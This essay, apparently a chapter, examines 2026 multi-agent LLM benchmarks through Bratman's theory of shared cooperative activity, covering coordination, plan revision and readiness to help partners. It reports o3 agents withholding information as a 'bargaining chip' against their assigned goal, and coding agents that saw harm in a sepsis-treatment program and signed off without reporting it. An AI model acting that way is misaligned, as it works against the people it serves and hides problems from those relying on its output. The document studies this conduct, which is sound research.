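The number of soups a team serves depends on both how well each member cooks and how well the members coordinate. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *CoCoBench*, which gave 11 models 897 simulated household tasks, each with two to four robots. The tasks tested whether the robots could divide up chores, do steps in the right order, share a single knife, or pass objects to one another via a table or container.

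Each kind of task has its own coordination score between 0 and 1. For passing objects, the score is 1 − (o + w)/h, or zero if that is negative. Here h is the number of successful handoffs, o is the number of times the table or container overflowed, and w is the number of times a robot waited at an empty one. A team that makes ten handoffs with one overflow and two waits scores 0.7, whether or not it finishes the task.

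GPT-5.6-sol did best overall, completing 84.8% of the tasks with an average coordination score of 0.90. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 78.5%, although its plans obeyed the coordination rules in 96.3% of episodes. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 63.1% but obeyed the rules in only 47.2% of episodes. So a team can follow the coordination rules and still fail the task, or complete the task while breaking them.

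However, in these runs one model received the camera views from all the robots and chose every action. Because there was only one planner, the robots' movements were not a case of mutual responsiveness.

Chen and colleagues gave each robot its own planner in only one comparison, which covered 240 of the tasks and four of the models. Central planning succeeded on 48.0% of these tasks. Separate planners succeeded on 39.6% when they could send messages and 36.7% when they couldn't, so messages closed only about a quarter of the gap. The average coordination scores, in the same order, were 0.69, 0.65 and 0.63.

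The messages described what the sender was doing and would do next, so the small improvement suggests that the planners made some use of information about one another. But each planner also received a live report of the team's progress, and could react to that without considering its partners. Robots could also get a perfect handoff score by keeping to a fixed rhythm that happened to suit everyone. The score helps show where coordination broke down, but a high score isn't enough to establish responsiveness.

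In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026) used separate agents throughout, which explored, mined, built and fought in a survival game. Some tasks required several agents to act on the same target at the same moment, and others required one agent to finish within a short time what another had started. An agent can't reliably do either by following a fixed routine, because it has to time its actions to its partner's.

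At the hardest setting, teams of GPT-5.4 agents and teams of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents earned fairly similar shares of the available reward for ordinary achievements (11.8% and 13.8%), but the Gemini teams earned far more of the reward for coordinated ones (17.5%, compared with 4.2% for the GPT-5.4 teams). When Tessera and colleagues mixed different models in one team, the agents earned more of the ordinary reward than single-model teams did, but less of the coordination reward.

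### Unfamiliar partners

Copies of one model may coordinate just by making the same choices, which is less likely with an unfamiliar partner. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) paired different models in a simple signalling game. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob can guess which it is. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can turn on a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall and let Bob see the animal.

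The players haven't agreed on what the light means, so the sensible choice is to remove the wall, which guarantees 5 points. Gemini 3 Pro instead consistently used the light to signal a cat. In one game, GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took the light to mean a dog and called this "the natural convention". Pairs of different models generally scored well below 5. Newer models were not reliably better, and GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2 did.

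Bob was responding to what Alice had done and trying to win points for both of them, but he mistakenly assumed that she shared his convention. He had no chance during the game to discover the mistake and adjust, so the game is better evidence of how models predict a stranger than of how they respond to one over time.

An agent can also predict its partner correctly and still fail to coordinate with it. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026) paired agents running GPT-4o, an older model, with unfamiliar Overcooked players that preferred particular jobs. In an open kitchen, a standard agent identified its partner's current job 78% of the time. When it was right, it still chose or continued a job that didn't complement its partner's in 41% of decisions.

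Goel and colleagues then added a program that monitored the partner's movements and interrupted the agent when those movements contradicted its current estimate of the partner's job. The agent identified the job about as often as before, 79% of the time, but the rate of unsuitable choices fell to 20%. In a ring-shaped kitchen, that rate fell from 38% to 28%. The original problem was not entirely the model's fault, because the standard software normally prompts it for a new decision only when its current job ends or fails. As in the kitchen with the bad apple, a program outside the model helped determine when the model considered new information.

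*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing mutual responsiveness by using partners that could adapt in return. It paired GPT-6.1 with a small neural network in an Overcooked kitchen with a divider down the middle. Every recipe needed an ingredient from each side, and the two players couldn't speak, so they had to settle on a recipe by watching each other. They played in rounds of five episodes, and before each new episode GPT-6.1 received a summary of the earlier ones in that round.

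GPT-6.1 succeeded in every episode with partners that always made the same recipe, and in 89% of episodes with adaptive partners that could make any recipe. Either result could occur with only one agent responding to the other. GPT-6.1 could follow a partner that never changed its recipe, and an adaptive partner could follow whatever recipe GPT-6.1 chose.

GPT-6.1's success rate fell to 33% when each adaptive partner could make only two of six recipes and the model had to find out which. This is a poor result, since an agent choosing at random has a one-in-three chance of picking a recipe its partner can make. But the rate improved with experience, from 16% in the first episode of a round to 46% in the fifth.

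Biswas and colleagues trained a neural network agent with adaptive partners, and it succeeded in 77% of episodes in this setting. It often picked up one ingredient and held it while watching its partner. A partner that could make the recipe tended to fetch the matching ingredient sooner. When the partner couldn't make it, the agent switched to one of the partner's recipes in 61% of episodes. Each player's next move depended on the other's, and these adjustments helped them finish a dish. GPT-6.1 needed repeated episodes to work out what its partner could make, which suggests that it adjusted more readily between attempts than during them.

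## Mutual responsiveness in intention

At a rehearsal, the violist tells the rest of the quartet that she wants to play the slow movement more slowly than last year. The cellist realises that he'll run out of bow on his long notes, so he marks in his part where he will now change direction. He is changing his plan because of hers, not in response to anyone's playing, since nobody has played a note yet. She may change her plan in turn if he tells her that the long notes will sound weak at that speed.

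Participants are mutually responsive in intention when each forms and revises subplans in light of the other's subplans, in ways that keep the joint activity J on course. Bratman's 2014 account, as Ludwig quotes it, requires responsiveness "in sub-intention and action", which covers both the cellist's pencil marks and his listening during the concert. In his 2022 lecture, Bratman describes each participant's practical thinking as sensitive to and supportive of the others'. People also revise their plans during an activity, but the clearest tests are those in which neither participant has yet acted on the plans in question, because any adjustment must then be a response to a plan.

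### Responding to a plan that nobody can see yet

Suppose two agents share a kitchen with one pot. If agent B has already put rice in the pot, agent A can see that it's taken and will probably plan around it, even with no idea what B is doing. Now suppose B has only said that it will need the pot once it has washed the rice. The pot is still on the shelf, so A has to take account of the message, work out that its plan to boil potatoes clashes with B's, and give up an option that still looks available. If A ignores the message, nothing goes wrong until B needs the pot.

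Plans are in one respect easier to respond to than actions, because B can announce what it is going to do, whereas an agent that only watches B move has to guess. An agent that is good with language but slow to react might therefore do better with announced plans than with movements. Many experiments don't allow this comparison. According to *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026), researchers rarely separate reacting to a partner's observable state from anticipating its behaviour, so it is easy to mistake better coordination for evidence that agents model their partners.

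### Four steps from a message to a changed plan

An agent can complete some of the steps in responding to a partner's plan but not the rest, so each step needs its own evidence. For example, the cellist may hear what the violist says, nod, mark his part, and still play the old way at the concert out of habit.

An agent has to hear its partner's plan before it can respond to it. For a language-model agent, hearing the plan means having the message in its context when it next makes a plan. A log of sent messages doesn't establish this. Paliskara and colleagues found that agents placing group orders often did so before reading a request that a partner had sent.

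An agent *acknowledges* a message when it replies in a way that shows the message has registered. Acknowledgment is weak evidence of anything further, because language models readily write "Got it" whatever they do next.

The agent's new plan has to depend on what its partner plans. The test is the same as for responsiveness in action, but with announced plans in place of actions. A passes if it would have chosen a different subplan, one that gave J a better chance, had B announced a different plan. An agent may be right to keep its plan when the partner's plan doesn't affect it, so an experimenter has to choose partner plans that call for different responses.

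*Keeping the revision.* The agent has to stick to the new plan until it acts. Under Bratman's stability norm, an agent should resist reconsidering an intention when it has learned nothing new. But if the violist changes her mind about the tempo, the cellist should change his markings again.

This last step may be especially hard for language models. Sen Sharma and colleagues found that a coding model seems to work out its goal again at short intervals by rereading its task. If agents in teams do the same, a revision may last only as long as it outweighs the original instructions in the agent's context.

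### Hearing without using

In CooperBench's expectation failures, agents had a partner's plan in context but did not revise their own actions in response. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a similar breakdown in *The Collaboration Tax*, using 32 kinds of puzzle, such as finding a path or satisfying a set of constraints. A single agent could usually solve these puzzles when it saw the whole thing. They then gave two copies of a model different parts of each puzzle, neither of which was enough to determine the answer, and let them exchange messages.

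The collaboration tax is the difference between the two average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

tax = score of one agent with the whole puzzle − score of the pair

A model that scores 0.9 alone and 0.6 in a pair loses 0.3 by working with a partner. Across 11 models, the weakest lost roughly half of their solo score, and stronger models lost less.

Sun and colleagues identified four lapses in the failed conversations. Agents stated things that neither part of the puzzle supported, failed to ask for facts they lacked, answered without first combining the two parts, or accepted a partner's answer without working through it. Failure to combine the parts was the best single predictor of how much performance the pairs lost. When the researchers added an instruction to prevent each lapse, the pairs recovered about 38% of the loss, with a margin of error of 14 points. Without the instruction to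 rework a partner's answer, they recovered about 10%. The agents could evidently make better use of what they heard than they did by default, but most of the loss remained.

These results show that agents don't reliably use the information their partners give them in conversation. They don't measure how well agents revise plans, because these agents only had to exchange facts about a puzzle and produce an answer. But an agent that accepts an answer without checking it might also agree to a plan without noticing that the plan is incompatible with its own.

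The kitchen experiments by Goel and colleagues suggest that an agent also needs something to make it reconsider its plan. Their monitoring program estimated what job the partner was doing. In one version, the program only added this estimate to the agent's prompt. In another, it used the estimate only to decide when to interrupt the agent and make it plan again. The second version produced higher average scores in seven of nine settings, although scores varied widely.

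Constant reconsideration did not raise the average score. In the open kitchen, with partners that preferred plating and washing, agents that the program interrupted about twice per episode averaged 1,533. Agents that had to reconsider every ten steps made 43 new plans per episode and averaged 1,490. This fits the stability norm, since an agent loses little by reconsidering only when it learns something new. But these partners announced nothing, so the agents were responding to movements rather than to announced plans.

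### A log of plans and interruptions

To find out whether messages change plans, researchers need a record of the plans. *COOP²* (Yang, Nourzad and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps one. Before acting, each agent has to state a plan in a fixed form, with a target, such as a particular tree, and a list of actions. The game world pauses until every agent has a plan. When a message arrives, it interrupts the recipient, which has to choose whether to resume its plan or replan, and give a reason. The log links the plans, messages, choices and reasons to what the agents then do and the results.

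In the main game, agents gather resources and make tools. One agent can collect wood without a tool. Coal takes two agents with wooden pickaxes, iron takes three with stone pickaxes, and a diamond takes three with iron pickaxes. Each attempt can fail in four ways. The agents may be too far from the resource (a spatial constraint), fail to act at the same moment (temporal), have too few capable members present (participation), or lack something they needed to obtain first (dependency). Yang and colleagues scored how far the agents fell short of each constraint, from 0 (fully met) to 1.

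They tested three models in teams of three and six, in this game and in a second one about pushing heavy blocks. Agents worked without messages, under a leader, or after a discussion in which they spoke in turn. This makes 36 settings, which they ran five times each. The results for three GPT-5.4 agents in the main game look like this, with standard deviations for the scores:

| | No messages | With a leader | Discussion in turn |
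|---|---|---|---|
| Unmet dependencies | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Score | 809 ± 406 | 267 ± 174 | 182 ± 85 |
| Game steps completed | 100 | 68 | 54 |
| Score per step | 8.2 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| Interruptions | 0 | 19 | 22 |

Agents that talked made fewer attempts without the right tools, but they scored much lower, mainly because each episode's time limit included time spent reasoning, talking and waiting for others. As a result, teams that discussed their plans completed only about half as many steps as silent ones.

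The score per step also fell, but it could have fallen even if talking didn't make the agents play worse, because later steps in an episode are worth more than early ones. Wood earns 1 point, stone 10, coal and iron 25, and a diamond 80, and the agents need the lower-scoring resources to make the tools for the higher-scoring ones. A team that runs out of time halfway misses its most valuable steps, which lowers its average. Yang and colleagues also found that later speakers tended to follow earlier ones, which made them less likely to turn to new or more valuable resources.

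Teams that talked had fewer unmet dependencies, perhaps because agents used each other's plans, but perhaps partly because they pursued easier targets. A team that collects only wood, for example, will never lack a tool. Six GPT-5.4 agents that spoke in turn had no unmet dependencies, but they completed only 21 steps and scored 35, so they can't have attempted much that was difficult. Comparing attempts at the same resource would help to separate the two explanations.

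With a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, messages increased unmet dependencies in teams of three from 0.23 to 0.57 with a leader and to 0.44 with discussion. Leaders assigned jobs that workers didn't have the tools for, and the workers followed these orders anyway. They were planning in light of a message, but in a way that didn't keep J on course. The workers' instructions also required them to follow the leader's directives and acknowledge its messages, so their obedience and acknowledgements aren't good evidence of responsiveness among peers.

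The discussions are closer to planning among peers. Later speakers took account of earlier messages and chose more closely aligned tasks, which is the best sign in this experiment that agents form plans in light of what others say. Following an earlier speaker is often sensible, since no agent can collect iron alone. But the influence seems to have run mainly from earlier speakers to later ones, and mutual responsiveness requires the first speaker to be open to revising its plan as well.

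Yang and colleagues count the interruptions but don't report how many led an agent to replan. GPT-5.4 agents in the discussions committed to a new plan about every four steps, compared with every five or six in the silent teams, so some messages probably prompted revisions, although the agents may just have made shorter plans.

Talking didn't always hurt performance this much. For six GPT-5.4-mini agents, having a leader raised the average score from 87 to 142, though scores varied widely. The block-pushing game adds little evidence because its scores ranged only from 0 to 6.

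### When a program finds the clash

Yang and colleagues also built a repair method that intervenes before the agents act. It groups the agents' plans by target and uses simple rules to predict whether each group will meet the constraints. If a failure looks likely, it opens a temporary channel for the agents concerned and identifies the constraint they are about to violate. The agents then discuss the problem and replan, and can bring in other agents. Afterwards, the method skips that target for a while so that the same agents don't spend all their time on repairs.

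The researchers report that this improves results in both games, but they trace only one run in detail, with three GPT-5.4-mini agents and a leader. The agents had enough wood to make tools but still planned to collect more. After the first repair, their plans shifted towards making tools. They began collecting stone and later reached coal, and their score rose sharply near the end.

Mutual responsiveness involves both detecting that plans conflict and changing them. Here the program detected the conflict and the agents changed their plans, so it is debatable whose responsiveness this is. That division doesn't by itself disqualify the agents. Two friends who rearrange their week after a shared calendar warns them of a clash are still responding to each other's plans.

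But the friends rearrange their week around each other's wishes. An agent in the repair channel may be responding only to the warning that it lacks a pickaxe, and a solo player would have the same reason to make one. The traced run therefore shows agents revising a plan after learning that it will fail, which is ordinary means-end reasoning. It doesn't show that they would have noticed the problem by considering their partners' plans. Counting the program as part of the agents, much as a notebook might be part of how a forgetful person plans, seems strained, because the program reads everyone's plans and belongs to no agent in particular, which makes it more like a coordinator that gives no orders.

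### Keeping a plan over many rounds

Long tasks are more informative about the fourth step, because a revision is of little use if the agent forgets it before it matters. *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of 3 to 20 agents with different skills on 100 tasks in an online role-playing game. In one of the simplest, a lumberjack cuts logs, a woodworker turns them into sticks, and a wizard makes a staff from the sticks. The agents took turns, with a limit of 25 to 55 rounds depending on the task. They could see what was near them but had to use chat to learn what their teammates were planning. Forty-five of the tasks had three agents, but the largest teams were well beyond the size Bratman has in mind.

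Teams running Gemini 3 Flash did best, with a success rate of 52.0%. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 45% and GPT-5 Mini 36%. These are small models, so the rates don't show what the strongest models of late 2026 can do. The Gemini teams also met 71.5% of the tasks' individual requirements on average, which means many teams failed tasks after meeting a good part of the requirements.

Shu and colleagues list poor communication, confusion about roles, and an inability to maintain shared plans across rounds among the main causes of failure. The last is the closest any of these experiments comes to describing a failure to keep a revised plan. But the researchers don't count how often it happened, and a team can also fail late because it runs out of rounds or loses a fight.

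They sorted 61 faulty messages from the Gemini teams. In 23 of them, an agent repeated something the others already knew or referred to a situation that had passed. One agent asked about sticks after the wizard had finished the staff. An agent with such an outdated picture of its partner may keep to a plan it should have changed, which is a different mistake from dropping a good revision.

The Gemini agents succeeded on 22.9% of tasks when they couldn't chat, and on 17.6% when they couldn't chat but started with a shared plan written by humans. When they could chat but had no such plan, they succeeded on 52.0%. Shu and colleagues suggest that silent agents with a fixed plan got stuck waiting for steps that others hadn't completed, because they couldn't check on progress or repair the plan.

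There is little evidence that the plan did harm. Judging from the percentages, the researchers ran the silent conditions on only about 35 tasks, so the gap between them is about two tasks. Chat made a much larger difference, which fits the idea that teams need to revise their plans as they go. But chat also let agents report what they had just made or were carrying, and such reports might help a team a great deal even if no agent changed its plan in response to another's.

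Shu and colleagues also measured the share of a team's actions, including messages, that contributed to its result. They started with the action that achieved the goal and worked backwards, using a language model to judge which earlier actions had helped. In one run of the staff task, 12 of 27 actions (44%) contributed.

The Gemini teams averaged 0.320 with every failed task counted as zero, and 0.609 on the tasks they completed. The researchers interpret the lower figure as less than a third of all actions contributing to success, which overstates how wasteful the agents were. Even a high figure wouldn't establish responsiveness, since assembly-line workers who never adjusted to one another could score a perfect 1.

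Messages used up turns in this game, as they used up time in *COOP²*. GPT-5 Mini agents sent 44 messages per task, four times as many as the Gemini agents, and succeeded less often.

### Agreeing on a plan and carrying it out

Researchers can separate the steps more clearly if agents have to state exactly what they are agreeing to. *GenCoord* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a protocol for this in the building game Minecraft. In one example, agent A knows that somebody has ordered a crafting table, but only agent B knows which of them is supposed to make it. A proposes to hand over planks and asks B to make the table. If the job is A's, B counters by asking A to make the table and then hand it over, and A writes a new proposal.

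Zhu and colleagues check whether the two agents formed a commitment, whether they fulfilled it, and whether the result was what the task required. A pair that agrees on a handover but never makes it fails the second check, while a pair that carries out an agreed but wrong division of labour fails only the third. An ordinary success rate would count both as failures without distinguishing them.

The protocol also avoids much of the delay that hurt the talking teams in *COOP²*. Small language models trained to use its compact message format matched the success of agents that communicated in free-form language, and their median time to reach a commitment was 68% lower.

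However, the experiment is limited evidence of mutual responsiveness. B's counteroffer comes from a fixed rule, so only A's language model has to revise anything. Once the agents have a commitment, ordinary software turns it into actions and carries them out. The model has no chance to return to its old plan, so a fulfilled commitment doesn't show that the model would have kept it.

The evidence is therefore strongest for the first two steps. Agents plainly receive and acknowledge one another's plans, though not always in time to use them. Some evidence suggests that they also revise their plans because of what they receive, as the later speakers in *COOP²* seem to have done, but there is little evidence that peers revise in response to each other. Whether agents keep revisions they could abandon is still open.

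A log like the one Yang and colleagues built could supply much of the missing evidence. It records an agent's plan before a message, its choice to resume or replan, any new plan, and the actions that followed. Investigators could count how many revised plans the agents carried out and how many they dropped without having learned anything new. To show that a partner's plan caused a revision, they would also have to change the partner's plan and see whether the agent's plan changed with it.

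## Readiness to help a partner

Two singers can adjust to each other's plans at rehearsal and to each other's tempo on stage, and still not be prepared to help if the other forgets a line. In his 1992 paper, Bratman treats readiness to help as a separate requirement for shared cooperative activity and calls it a commitment to mutual support.

### The unhelpful singers

Bratman imagines two people singing a duet. Each intends that they sing it, and their subplans mesh. Each expects the other to get the notes right, but neither would help the other through a stumble. If the soprano lost her place, for example, the tenor could bring her back in by singing her next note, but he would let her flounder.

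Like ordinary duettists, these singers aim at the same performance, rely on each other's intention to give it, and listen to each other while it goes well. Bratman accepts that they sing together intentionally but denies that their singing is a shared cooperative activity, because they lack the commitment to support each other. An audience could notice this lack only if one of them made a mistake.

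The unhelpful singers also differ from the two admirers of Ayn Rand who sing together after disclaiming all obligations to each other, because either admirer might still gladly help the other.

It is hard to say how much help the commitment requires, since few singers would ruin their own performance to rescue a partner's. Hoffman calls mutual support fragile and notes that Bratman settles for a weak version, in which each participant would help in at least some relevant circumstance. Under that version, a tenor could meet the commitment even if he would sing only one note for his partner.

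### Help with the luggage

In his later work, Bratman argues that readiness to help comes with the intention itself. Suppose two people intend to travel to Boston together, and one of them can't board the plane without help with her luggage. Her companion intends that they both go, so her getting on the plane is part of what he intends. If he knows that she needs his help, means-end coherence puts him under rational pressure to give it. Consistency also requires him not to get in her way.

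On this argument, a companion who knowingly leaves her with the luggage is irrational, other things being equal. Bratman doesn't think this means he has broken an obligation to her. Accordingly, the conditions Ludwig sets out from the 2014 book include no separate commitment to mutual support.

The unhelpful singers are still possible, and they need not be irrational. If the tenor intends that they sing the duet, and knows that it will collapse unless he sings the soprano's note, means-end coherence requires him either to sing the note or to give up the intention. The stability norm doesn't require him to keep it, because the soprano's stumble is new information.

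Persistence interdependence handles this case better. The soprano has lost her place, but she still intends that they sing. If the tenor's intention disappears at that moment, it wasn't set to last as long as hers. A defender of the singers could reply that the condition holds only "other things equal", and that they aren't equal after a stumble. But if one wrong note is enough to suspend the condition, it rules out very little. Bratman's later list therefore seems to make a separate commitment to help redundant when helping takes little effort and the partner's need is obvious. When helping demands a lot, the tenor may reasonably reconsider, and the list doesn't specify how much he must be willing to do.

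The luggage argument also explains only one motive for helping. In *Helping Others in Interaction*, Salice and Satne (2020) discuss two philosophers, Alba and Simon, who are writing a paper together. Alba notices that one of Simon's conclusions doesn't follow from his argument, so she repairs the argument. On Bratman's theory she has to act, because otherwise her own intention that they write the paper may fail. She knows the repair benefits Simon, but she need not intend to benefit him. Salice and Satne call this indirect help. If Alba also intends to help Simon reach his goal, the help is direct, and Salice and Satne argue that a second factor, such as her liking him, is needed to explain it.

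Salice and Satne argue that when people act as members of a group, and not as individuals with linked intentions, the shared intention itself requires direct help. Bratman's theory doesn't need this stronger kind of sharing, so a test of his conditions only has to show that an agent helps its partner because J would otherwise fail, whether or not it cares about the partner.

### When helping costs nothing

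According to the luggage argument, an agent has no excuse for not helping its partner if it intends a joint result, knows what the partner needs and can supply it without losing anything. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, set up an experiment that met these conditions. Ten copies of one model played employees of a company for 20 rounds. They started with different pieces of information from a total of 100, such as a department's budget. Each agent always had two tasks, each requiring four pieces. A public directory listed who held what. In every round, agents could request pieces, send them and submit finished tasks as often as they liked.

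Sending a piece cost nothing, and the sender kept its own copy. Sending also earned nothing, because only the agent that submitted a task received the revenue. But the researchers told all the agents to cooperate to maximise the system's overall revenue, and an agent that adopted this aim would answer every request.

A perfect team needs about two rounds per task, one to gather the pieces and one to submit. With ten agents, two tasks each and 20 rounds, that makes 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks. A simple program that followed the best policy completed 204 on average, and the researchers scored the models against this figure.

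A low score could mean that agents wouldn't help or that they couldn't manage the work. To find out which, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one condition, software requested every missing piece, and the agents decided whether to send it. In the other, software answered every request, and the agents only had to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks.

| Model | Ordinary play | Software makes the requests | Software answers the requests | Requests answered in ordinary play |
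|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% | 108.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% | 87.7% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% | 52.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% | 65.9% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% | 60.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% | 77.0% |

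The first three columns of figures give completed tasks as a share of the perfect score. The last column can exceed 100% because it counts information that agents sent without being asked. More capable models were not reliably more or less cooperative, but a sample of eight models, all from 2025 or earlier, could reveal only a strong trend.

Gemini 2.5 Flash seems to have been willing to help but not very capable. It did well when software made the requests and badly when it had to make them itself. OpenAI's o3 shows the opposite pattern. It could ask for information and submit tasks, since it reached 94.9% when software answered for its partners. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini failed mainly because they withheld information.

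It is doubtful that reluctance to help explains o3-mini's results. In ordinary play, o3-mini answered nearly all requests and reached half of the perfect score. When software made the requests, its score fell to about a third of that. Reluctance can't explain the fall, because the agents were just as free to help as before. GPT-5-mini's output also fell, by half, even though it answered a larger share of requests (65%, up from 45%). Both models also left more tasks unsubmitted when they already had all the pieces, which is unrelated to withholding help.

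A more likely explanation is that the agents lost track because they received so many messages, as the software asked every listed holder for every missing piece in every round. Gemini 2.5 Flash handled the same volume, so it wasn't unmanageable. But the condition measures both how well a model handles many requests and how willing it is to answer them.

Yadav and colleagues also searched the agents' private notes for phrases about withholding information or using it as leverage. Such phrases appeared in 39.3% of o3's notes, 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's and none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. They appeared in only 0.1% of o3-mini's notes, although o3-mini did badly in the runs searched. One o3 agent wrote that a piece of information "will be a great bargaining chip". Another planned to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need". The second agent seems to have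 misunderstood how sending worked, since senders always kept their copies.

The case for real unwillingness is therefore good for o3, weaker for GPT-5-mini and poor for o3-mini. The effects of a bonus for sharing also support this. When senders earned a tenth of a task's value for each piece they shared, o3's output nearly tripled, from 34 tasks to 100, while o3-mini's rose by a fifth. An agent that already intended the group's success shouldn't have needed the bonus. However, o3 also improved by 83% when the researchers just explained the best policy, so it may partly have failed to understand what cooperating involved.

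o3 answered 60% of the requests it received. That satisfies the weak version of Bratman's commitment, which requires an agent to help in some relevant circumstance. The luggage argument sets a more useful standard. An o3 agent that held back a piece to bargain with was serving its own tasks at the expense of the revenue it had been told to maximise. If it had intended that revenue, its partner's need would have given it a reason to send the piece, regardless of what it got in return.

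### Problems in someone else's part

Yadav's agents mostly had to respond to requests, but a good partner also notices trouble nobody has mentioned. Srinivasan, Jones and colleagues came closer to testing this with their experiments on diffusion of responsibility in *Aligning AI Teams*. In one of the two software tasks, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

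No program could do both. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Treating 27 of them and discharging everyone else would already have cost $1,445 per patient. The agents had to compromise, and the researchers compared the compromises that teams and single agents reached. In the other task, agents built a news recommender that had to attract views without spreading misinformation.

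The experiment compared a single agent that built the whole program with a team in which a manager divided the program into eight modules and gave one to each of eight coders. The coders couldn't message one another. The experiment bears on Bratman's condition only indirectly, because the team members were not peers. But the coders shared a workspace and could run the combined program, so any of them could have discovered that it was missing sick patients.

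With Mythos Preview, the team's program caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's, by 59 percentage points. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, and 5 or less with Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.6. On the recommender, the gap was 3 points with Mythos Preview and between 12 and 17 with the other models. The table gives averages over the five models, in percentage points of the safety score.

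| | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent's lead over the ordinary team | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Lead that remains after allowing for testing, discovery and repair | 3.9 | 10.4 |
| Team's gain from a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team's gain from a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team's gain from both | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Team's gain from a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |

To explain the gap, the researchers had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the combined program, discovered harm and tried to fix it. These three behaviours account for 84% of the single agent's lead on the sepsis task, but only 16% on the recommender. The researchers observed the behaviours rather than controlled them, so even the larger figure doesn't prove that they caused the difference.

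Discovering harm is the most important step for judging readiness to help, because the luggage argument applies only to someone who knows that help is needed. In ordinary sepsis teams, some agent discovered harm in only about 27% of runs, so in most runs no agent had the chance to refuse to help. A team that intends a safe program is at fault if it fails to look for harm, but that is a different fault from seeing a partner struggle and not helping.

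When agents in teams discovered harm, they were less likely than single agents to try to fix it. Some deflected, which the researchers defined as saying that the problem needed fixing but that another agent should do it. But a coder that tells the right colleague about a fault has helped, and the researchers counted such a message as an attempted fix. In the clearest failures, an agent saw the harm and signed off without mentioning it.

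Srinivasan and colleagues point out that agents may stay within their own modules because they are following instructions, which is often sensible. The remedies support this explanation. A safety lead had explicit authority to change any file, and on the sepsis task the average gain from appointing one was slightly larger than the whole gap. Appointing a lead alone was much less consistent across models than combining a lead with a safety document, and it did almost nothing for the recommender. Still, giving the job to one agent was more effective than telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety, which didn't reliably help.

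This makes the teams look more like employees with job descriptions than like unhelpful singers. The tenor knows he could rescue the duet and prefers not to, whereas a coder that leaves a colleague's module alone may believe that repairing it isn't its job. With Mythos Preview, a group chat alone recovered 54 of the roughly 60 points the team had lost on sepsis, without putting anyone in charge of safety. Those agents were apparently ready to deal with the problem once they could discuss it. However, the manager ran the chat, and it made no such difference with Opus 4.6.

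### Habitual and selective help

Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, found that agents sometimes do each other favours even when they have separate tasks, no joint aim and no reward for helping. This isn't surprising, because developers train language models to help whoever writes to them. Helping alone therefore doesn't show that agents share an intention, just as a person who holds the door for strangers doesn't share an intention with each of them.

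We might still call such favours cooperation. The paper *Cooperation* argues that cooperating doesn't require a shared intention, and that philosophers have concentrated on too narrow a set of cases. If that is right, agents can cooperate by habit. But then a favour isn't evidence that they share an intention in Bratman's sense, and neither are the high scores in Yadav's experiment. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have sent information because it intended the group's success, or because it would send harmless information to anyone who asked. A test in which helping requires no sacrifice is good for exposing agents that won't help, since they have little reason to refuse, but it reveals little about why the others do.

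A shared intention should make agents help selectively. In Salice and Satne's distinction, a general habit of helping is a second factor, which operates whether or not there is a joint activity J. An agent that helps because it intends J should help with what J requires. Suppose agents A and B are building a web service together, and B needs test data that A can prepare only by using some of its own limited time. An experimenter could vary who needs the data and why.

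| Situation | If A helps from habit | If A helps because it intends that they build the service |
|---|---|---|
| B asks for data that the service needs | A helps | A helps |
| B asks for the same data for an unrelated errand | A helps about as often | A helps less often |
| An outsider asks for the same data | A helps about as often | A helps less often |
| B needs the data for the service but hasn't asked | A usually does nothing | A offers it if it notices the need |
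| The user cancels the service, and B still asks | A helps about as often | A helps less often |
| B asks for a change that would break the service | A tends to agree | A objects or suggests something else |

Helping has to require some sacrifice from A, because otherwise a partner with both motives would help everyone and the differences would vanish. People who share an intention are often kind to strangers too, so the test should compare the rows rather than count how often A helps overall. The requests should also have the same wording and instructions, since an instruction to "help your teammates" would produce selective help by itself.

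Even a clear difference wouldn't establish all of Bratman's structure. A might want the service and regard B as a tool for getting it, just as teammates who covered for a faulty cook in the Overcooked experiment may have cared only about the soup. The experimenter could therefore let A choose between preparing the data for B and writing B's part itself, when both would take equally long. If A intends that they build the service by way of B's intention, it should normally help B do its part, as the traveller carries his companion's bag instead of flying to Boston without her.

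It would also help to know what A does for a partner that can't repay it. An o3 agent that uses information to bargain might be generous to a partner with something to trade and ignore one with nothing, although the group's revenue depends equally on both. Researchers could test for this by making small changes to Yadav's environment. They could charge agents a little for each piece of information they send, include partners that hold nothing the sender needs, and add a second company whose revenue doesn't count towards the first one's total. An agent that intends its own company's success should then help a colleague with nothing to trade before it helps an agent from the other company.

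## What passing or failing the conditions would show

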